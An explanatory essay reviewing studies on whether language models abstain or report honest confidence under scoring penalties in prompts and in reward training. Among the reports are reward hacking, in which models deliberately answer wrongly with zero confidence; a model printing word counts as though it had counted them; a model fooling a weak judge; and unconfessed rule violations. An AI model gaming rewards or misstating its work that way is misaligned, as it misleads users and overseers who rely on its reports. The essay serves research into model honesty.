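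The prompt may partly explain the models' behaviour, because it told them to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which could reasonably be read as a request to answer. Behaviour barely changed when Wang and colleagues told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but that version of the prompt still asked for a best answer.

### One line about how to reply

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested how much such wording matters. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from three stages of post-training in four small open models: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half the questions were ordinary trivia from TriviaQA, and half came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

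Moon used the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues, which states the threshold *t* and gives *t* points for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

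At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Including a scoring rule affected abstention, but the threshold it stated had almost no effect. A sentence that allowed the models to say "I don't know", with no points or threshold, produced 55 per cent abstention, far more than the rule did without the extra line.

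When the models could abstain, they chose fairly well which questions to answer. With the extra line about the form of the reply and a threshold of 0.75, they answered only 9 per cent of the questions but got 84 per cent of those right, compared with 47 per cent when the prompt told them never to abstain. So the models had some ability to judge when they were likely to be right, and adding the line led them to use it, though raising the stakes did not.

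Abstention was already at 93 per cent for the lowest threshold, so it could not rise much. A model that put its chance of being right below 50 per cent on nearly every question would also be correct to decline those questions at every threshold. But four other open models abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent of questions with the extra line, so their abstention could have risen much further. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased it by at most 3.4 points.

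Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50 per cent sure has no reason to answer it when it needs to be 90 per cent sure. Without the extra line, the models contradicted themselves in this way on an average of 13.5 per cent of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40 per cent. Some of these reversals may be noise, and Moon notes that stating a threshold could change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If neither explains a reversal, the model was not comparing a fixed estimate with the threshold.

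### Paying for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the points for abstaining as well as the penalty. When a model said "I don't know", they used a second prompt to make it guess, so they could check whether it had abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

Their full prompt asks for a confidence rating, states the scoring and adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With this prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained much more often on PopQA questions it would have got wrong (64 per cent) than on those it would have got right (19 per cent).

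The next table shows the results of changing one number at a time in a version without the five principles. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* × (points for a right answer) − (1 − *p*) × (penalty) is more than the points for abstaining. The fourth column is calculated from this rule.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Would-be errors declined | Would-be right answers given |
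|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer from 70 to 99.4 per cent, but GPT-5-mini behaved almost exactly as before. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions, when it should have answered none because answering earned at most 1 point. When a right answer earned 100 points, it should have guessed nearly every time, but it still declined 40 per cent of the questions it would have got wrong.

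GPT-5-mini evidently wasn't calculating expected scores. The pattern looks more like a response to a hint that the user welcomes "I don't know". Moon reads these results similarly, suggesting that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the five principles of good conduct, which had no points attached, did more than adding a reward for abstaining to improve the choice of which questions to answer. A blunter instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain made Llama 3 8B abstain on all but 0.2 per cent of the questions. Moon's extra line had a similar effect.

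### Why some models did abstain more

In other studies, models did abstain more at higher thresholds. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did so in all cases but one, and GPT-4o also abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues raised the confidence it needed to answer.

The size and quality of the models probably explain part of the difference. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models a set of SimpleQA questions with the same rule that Kalai and colleagues had used. None abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Since the rule had the same wording in both studies, its wording can't explain why the leading models responded and the small ones didn't. (The two studies used different graders and different numbers of questions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

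But RiskEval included capable commercial models, and they barely responded to the penalty. Its prompt gave only the points, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a confidence threshold of 91 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt stated the threshold directly. It told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing it down, compare this with the threshold, and then reply with the number of its answer or with "5" to ask an all-knowing adviser for help. Abstaining was one of five possible numbers, and the prompt presented it as getting advice rather than as failing to answer.

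Even this prompt barely affected Gemma until the researchers reworded it. With 13 of their 20 versions, Gemma abstained more than 80 per cent of the time at a threshold of 100 per cent. If they had stopped at the first prompt, they would have reported that Gemma hardly responds to a threshold. But the final result partly reflects their choice of the version that worked best.

The range of thresholds can also affect the measured response. Kumaran and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent, while Moon's main comparison used 50 to 90. At the extremes, a model can follow the instruction without estimating its own confidence, since confidence can't exceed 100 per cent. Including the extremes can therefore produce a strong overall response even if the model does poorly in the middle of the range.

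A model can respond to the threshold without following it. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when it needed to be only 10 per cent sure. A random guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered practically every question.

GPT-4o has also made the opposite mistake, answering when it should have refused. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested it and five other models from 2024 under a scoring rule that gave zero points for a right answer or a refusal and deducted a point for a wrong answer. Answering could not improve a model's score, yet the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the time on hard science questions. GPT-4o's apparent caution or boldness seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the choice.

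### What a flat response could mean

A model that can't judge its answers should respond in much the same way whatever the penalty, and Qwen3-Next's inflated confidence fits that explanation. The explanation fits the models Moon tested less well. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was right and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon then corrected these probabilities using known results and kept only the answers above the threshold. This left answers to 46 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9, while accuracy rose from 71 to 89 per cent. The models' judgements therefore contained enough information for a sensible response to the stakes.

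However, the result depended heavily on the correction. Without it, the same procedure scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining. It also did worse than always abstaining when Moon applied a correction based on TriviaQA to the more obscure questions in PopQA. The models were better at ranking their answers than at estimating how likely each one was to be right. Ranking is enough to choose which tenth of the questions to answer, but deciding whether to answer a tenth or a half also requires the actual probabilities.

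Wu and colleagues tested whether the models could apply a threshold at all by replacing the question with a pure gamble, such as choosing one of four boxes, with the same points as before. When a win earned nothing and a loss took away a point, the models declined to gamble 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about expected scores but fail to do so when they also have to answer a question and judge their confidence.

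Overconfidence could also explain the contrast. The gamble is clearly likely to lose, but answering a science question seems to carry no risk if the model is certain of its answer, because right answers and refusals both score 0. GPT-4o was wrong on nearly half of these questions, so this explanation requires it to have been badly overconfident, but other experiments have found models that overconfident.

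Moon ruled out this kind of overconfidence with a prompt that showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

The final version of OLMo 3 was the most responsive of them. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55 per cent. With thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, that point rose only to 64 and 68 per cent. The model seems to have treated a higher threshold as a reason for more caution, but did not adjust by enough. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret because their own assessment of the answer influenced their choices about as much as the probability in the prompt, so they may have been applying the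 threshold to a number other than the stated probability.

As with the gamble, the models did better when there was no real question, averaging 0.182. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a question. Qwen3-14B also judged its own answers well, giving a right answer a higher probability of "True" than a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. It could therefore estimate its chances of being right and, to some extent, apply a threshold to a number it was given. Yet when it had to decide about its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. Neither a lack of self-knowledge nor a simple inability to use thresholds explains such a small increase.

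Wu and colleagues found that models could combine these abilities if they didn't have to do so all at once. The researchers split the task into three separate prompts, in which the model answered the question, rated its confidence and then decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's score on medical exam questions from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. Splitting the task also helped the two reasoning models they tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but both still scored below 0 on the hard science questions, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

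This could be evidence of unwillingness, where the model has what it needs to make a good decision but a trained habit makes it answer whenever it is given a question. Wang and colleagues attribute the RiskEval results to something like this. If such a habit exists, it can't be very strong in Moon's small models, since one line about the form of the reply made them abstain nine times out of ten. Alternatively, the models may not do the calculation. Wu and colleagues found that models explicitly calculated expected scores much more often when the decision had its own prompt.

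A more basic problem is that the points may not be an incentive for the model at all. Its training is over by the time it reads the prompt, and nothing happens to it if it loses 100 points. Zong and colleagues state that their payoffs exist only as words and never change the model's parameters. The prizes were worth something to Ramachandran's patients, whatever they believed about their arms, but nobody has shown that points in a prompt are worth anything to a model. If they aren't, we can't infer what training rewarded from a model's failure to respond to the penalty. A model that learned to answer because answering raised its score in training may keep answering whatever penalty the prompt states.

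This can't explain everything, because the same models that ignored hopeless odds on science questions did refuse the hopeless gamble. Points can affect a model as an instruction even if they aren't a reward. The experiments therefore test whether a model follows a complicated instruction, which requires it to understand the rule, estimate its chances and compare the two. A model could fail at this without being disposed to overclaim.

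Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the threshold, using 2,276 trivia questions. The training examples showed the correct decision at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, based on the corrected estimates. Afterwards, the model answered 31 per cent of the test questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9. But at 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 17 per cent, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. It seems to have learned only how to behave at the two training thresholds. It selected questions no better than a method based on which questions were hard for other models, so it may have learned to recognise hard questions without learning anything about itself.

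Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64 per cent of the questions at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75, and it almost never contradicted itself. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule for those thresholds any better than the rule for neighbouring ones. When the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93 per cent of the questions at 0.75. Moon trained this version only once. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better after training on just two thresholds, scoring higher at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, but that result also comes from a single run.

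In all these trials, the models learned by imitating examples of correct decisions, with no penalty for mistakes during training. A method called Reinforced Hesitation, by contrast, deducts points for wrong answers during training.

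## What happens when the reward in training is changed

The score in training determines how the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, whereas points offered in a prompt do not. A penalty in training can therefore make the penalised behaviour rarer whether or not the model understands the penalty. This makes retraining a stronger test of incentives, but the results are harder to interpret because training may change what a model can detect about itself as well as what it reports.

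*Honesty over Accuracy*, which introduced Reinforced Hesitation in November 2025, compares the two approaches. It first put penalties in the prompts of 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although between 6 and 36 per cent of their answers were wrong. Abstention also stayed near zero on school maths problems. Some models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but only on the graduate science questions of GPQA. GPT-4o abstained on 5 per cent of these with no penalty and on 21 per cent with a penalty of 100. On one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3's response pointed out an ambiguity, mentioned the possible loss of 5 points and gave "I don't know" as the safest reply, but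 then gave a wrong number.

### Training with a penalty for mistakes

The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty, using the same points as the reward. They began with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copy with no penalty got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell to 2 or 3 per cent (the paper's figures differ slightly), and the model abstained on about 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 per cent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

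The next table shows results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition maths.

| Penalty in training | Answering pays above | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

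A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced right answers by less than one per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 led the model to give about 19 fewer right answers and 2.5 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That still improves the total score if each mistake loses 10 points.

The medical questions allow a more direct comparison, because the same small model was tested with the penalty in its prompt and also trained with it. Before penalty training, raising the penalty in the prompt from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate from 6.6 to 5.9 per cent. After training, the copy penalised by 1 point abstained on 46 per cent of the questions, and the copy penalised by 5 points on 93 per cent. When the second copy did answer, it was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a copy trained without a penalty.

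### Rewarding an honest probability

A fixed penalty teaches a model when to answer, but not what confidence to state. To teach that, developers can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a model its best expected score when it states the true probability. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

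Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If it states 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Understating its confidence as 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, with *p* for the true chance and *r* for the reported one:

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

For a given answer, the model can reduce only the second part, and it does so by making *r* equal to *p*.

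A reward for correctness alone has no such effect. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0, a model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* points whether it reports 5 per cent confidence or 100. The reward therefore neither corrects nor encourages overstated confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier score in the reward. Their main reward gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs the model needed.

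| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, before training | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Six other tests, correctness only | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
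| Six other tests, correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The copy trained only for correctness was wrong on 37 per cent of the HotpotQA questions and had a Brier score of 0.37, exactly what it would get by reporting 100 per cent confidence every time. But the model was already badly overconfident before this training. Its calibration error on HotpotQA then fell because it gave more right answers, much as in Leng's experiments with RLHF. Training for correctness made calibration worse only on the other tests.

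Telling the model to analyse its uncertainty did not work as well as changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the copy trained only for correctness the same instructions for this analysis as the Brier-trained copy, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points.

### When a wrong answer earns more

If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. The reward that Damani and colleagues used prevents this. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher reward on average.

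Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the use of such loopholes *confidence reward hacking*. When they trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with the Brier score alone as the reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

A reward can also encourage hacking only on hard questions. Suppose the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score. A model that has a probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly then expects a reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 0.5. On those questions it does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0. On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, switching to this reward from one for correctness alone lowered accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions,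 from 43 to 23 per cent on medium ones and from 21 to 10 per cent on hard ones. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The calculation doesn't predict exactly when this happens. On one set of maths problems, the doubled score barely changed accuracy, even on hard questions, which the model got right only about a third of the time. On another, accuracy fell to zero, even on easy questions. An incentive to fail on purpose evidently has an effect only if the model comes across that strategy during training.

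A model may answer "Unknown" with zero confidence even when it could have answered the question, because training rewarded it for failing. This makes answers that look like honest admissions of ignorance harder to interpret.

Rewards that favour honesty can still differ in how they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier score penalises confidence that is 20 points too high exactly as much as confidence that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that pays *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, where *r* is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.7 is still best, but stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.13 points, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Under this reward, a model that can't state the exact chance is better off erring on the low side.

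Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how lenient each was towards overconfidence and used them to train three small models. Models trained with more lenient rewards generally stayed more overconfident, and those trained for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident. One model did not follow this pattern on a set of maths problems, which they attribute to its many badly formatted answers. The graded response is good evidence that reward affects stated confidence. In one maths set, however, the reward that was harshest on overconfidence cut accuracy on easy problems from 53 to 33 per cent, although in theory it gave the model no incentive to fail.

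### Rewarding honesty separately from the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach. After a model answers, a further message prompts it to write a report, called a *confession*. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and admissions in it don't lower the reward for the answer.

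In one example, a user asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put a number after each sentence, as though it had counted, and some of the numbers were wrong. In the confession, it wrote that it had failed to meet the word-count requirement.

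Rewarding a model for honesty removes the penalty for admitting a fault, which comes close to a test that would be hard to run on patients. A model that concealed its faults only because admitting them lowered its score should now admit them, but a model that hadn't noticed its faults still couldn't report them.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

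OpenAI says almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake, which would make them defects of self-knowledge. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because a model that hid a violation in both its answer and its confession would look much like one that had never noticed it.

The successful confessions are also ambiguous because the request requires the model to go through its instructions one by one, so it may discover a fault it had missed while answering. Similarly, a coding model found a bug in a patch only when researchers told it to look for bugs. The letter is a clearer case because the model had expressed its doubt before it answered.

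In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with its answers, which became less accurate as training went on. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks telling the truth was easier than inventing a story the judge would believe. It describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, so a model with more training might still learn to invent such stories.

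### Did the model know before it was retrained?

If a model becomes honest about its limits after a little retraining, this does not show that it knew them beforehand. Training can lower the Brier score by correcting either the internal estimate *q* or the way the model reports it. A model might also learn a general habit of hedging, much as patients who repeat an interview learn the expected answers.

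A failure to improve is not conclusive either. Several researchers had tried to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt stated, but the model's behaviour hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces one such failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards.

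Suppose half the attempts at a question are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the spread is 1, so the algorithm works with +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, so the algorithm again works with +1 and −1. The size of the penalty makes a difference only if a group of attempts contains all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

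He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties. Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19 per cent of questions when the prompt set an accuracy target of 10 per cent, and on 49 per cent when the target was 90 per cent. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the higher target. The earlier failure therefore didn't show that a model of this kind lacks the necessary self-knowledge. But the division can't explain every failure. *Honesty over Accuracy* used a version of the algorithm without it, and the abstention rate of its single model still varied by only 8 points as the stated penalty changed, compared with 34 points across separately trained copies.

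The easiest explanation to rule out is that the model has only learned a habit of hedging, because that would make it abstain on easy and hard questions alike. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the maths model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined 154 problems. The copy trained without a penalty got only 34 per cent of those right, compared with 88.5 per cent of all the problems. The measure of separation in the table above also tests for this habit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the measure because it doesn't depend on the threshold for abstaining or the model's overall accuracy.

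To find out whether training improved the ranking, researchers should compare models that abstain equally often. *Honesty over Accuracy* compares its own method with one like that of Damani and colleagues. When each model abstained on about 13 per cent of the maths problems, the one trained with the paper's own method answered 81.8 per cent of the problems correctly and 5.2 per cent wrongly, while the other answered 80.9 per cent correctly and 5.8 per cent wrongly. Two quite different rewards led to almost the same result, perhaps because both drew on the same information. But both models had been retrained, and the most important comparison is with the original model, made to decline the same number of questions according to its own token probabilities.

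Damani and colleagues come closest to this. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only copy's stated confidence was useless for picking out its mistakes, with a separation of 0.50, but the probabilities of the words in its answers achieved 0.72. The Brier-trained copy's stated confidence achieved 0.69. So the Brier score seems to have taught the model to report information that a copy without this training also contained. On maths, the word probabilities achieved only 0.52, while the Brier-trained copy reached 0.67. There, the training may have created a better estimate. (A probe of the other copy's internal states reached 0.65, so some of the information may have been present in another form.)

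**Transfer.** A model that has only learned which kinds of question to avoid should do badly on new subjects. On six other tests, the Brier-trained model kept nearly all its ability to separate right from wrong answers, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 21 points, so its confidence no longer closely matched how often it was right. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested its medical models on a second exam with a different style of question but the same subject. *CalibraRL* (2026), which also trains models to abstain, found that success on new data depended on which datasets were used for training and testing.

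Good transfer isn't decisive, because a sense of which questions are hard for everyone would also transfer. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They converted the agreement between a model's repeated answers into a probability of being right, and trained GPT-4.1-mini and a Llama model to state that probability in a single reply. On school maths, GPT-4.1-mini's separation rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy over the three training subjects hardly changed, so the model wasn't just getting better at the questions.

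In a sense, the models already had this information, since it came from their own answers. But a person whose answers change from day to day may not be aware of it. Steyvers and colleagues then asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to get right. A model that had gained access to a general estimate of its own success should have improved at this too, but training on one task didn't reliably help with the other. Training on both produced broader gains. These results suggest that the models had at least partly learned a particular way of reporting.

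If a model only has to start reporting an estimate it already has, a few examples might be enough. The models in these studies had far more. Each medical model in *Honesty over Accuracy* went through 150 rounds of 256 questions, with eight attempts at each question. That makes about 300,000 scored answers, which is plenty for learning something new. The researchers didn't vary the amount of training to see how little would be enough.

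In one transcript from *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained without a penalty wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong solution, although the paper claims that such remarks never appear without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, a model that got into similar trouble on the same puzzle said that it didn't know. Here the penalty seems to have changed what the model did about a difficulty it could already detect. At a penalty of 10, however, a model abandoned a puzzle one step before the solution, citing the time and the complexity, although the unpenalised copy had solved that puzzle every time.

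A better test would train one copy of a model to predict its own mistakes and another copy to predict a different model's mistakes, using the same small number of examples. If the first copy learned much faster, it probably already had information about itself. If both learned equally fast, they were probably learning which questions are hard.
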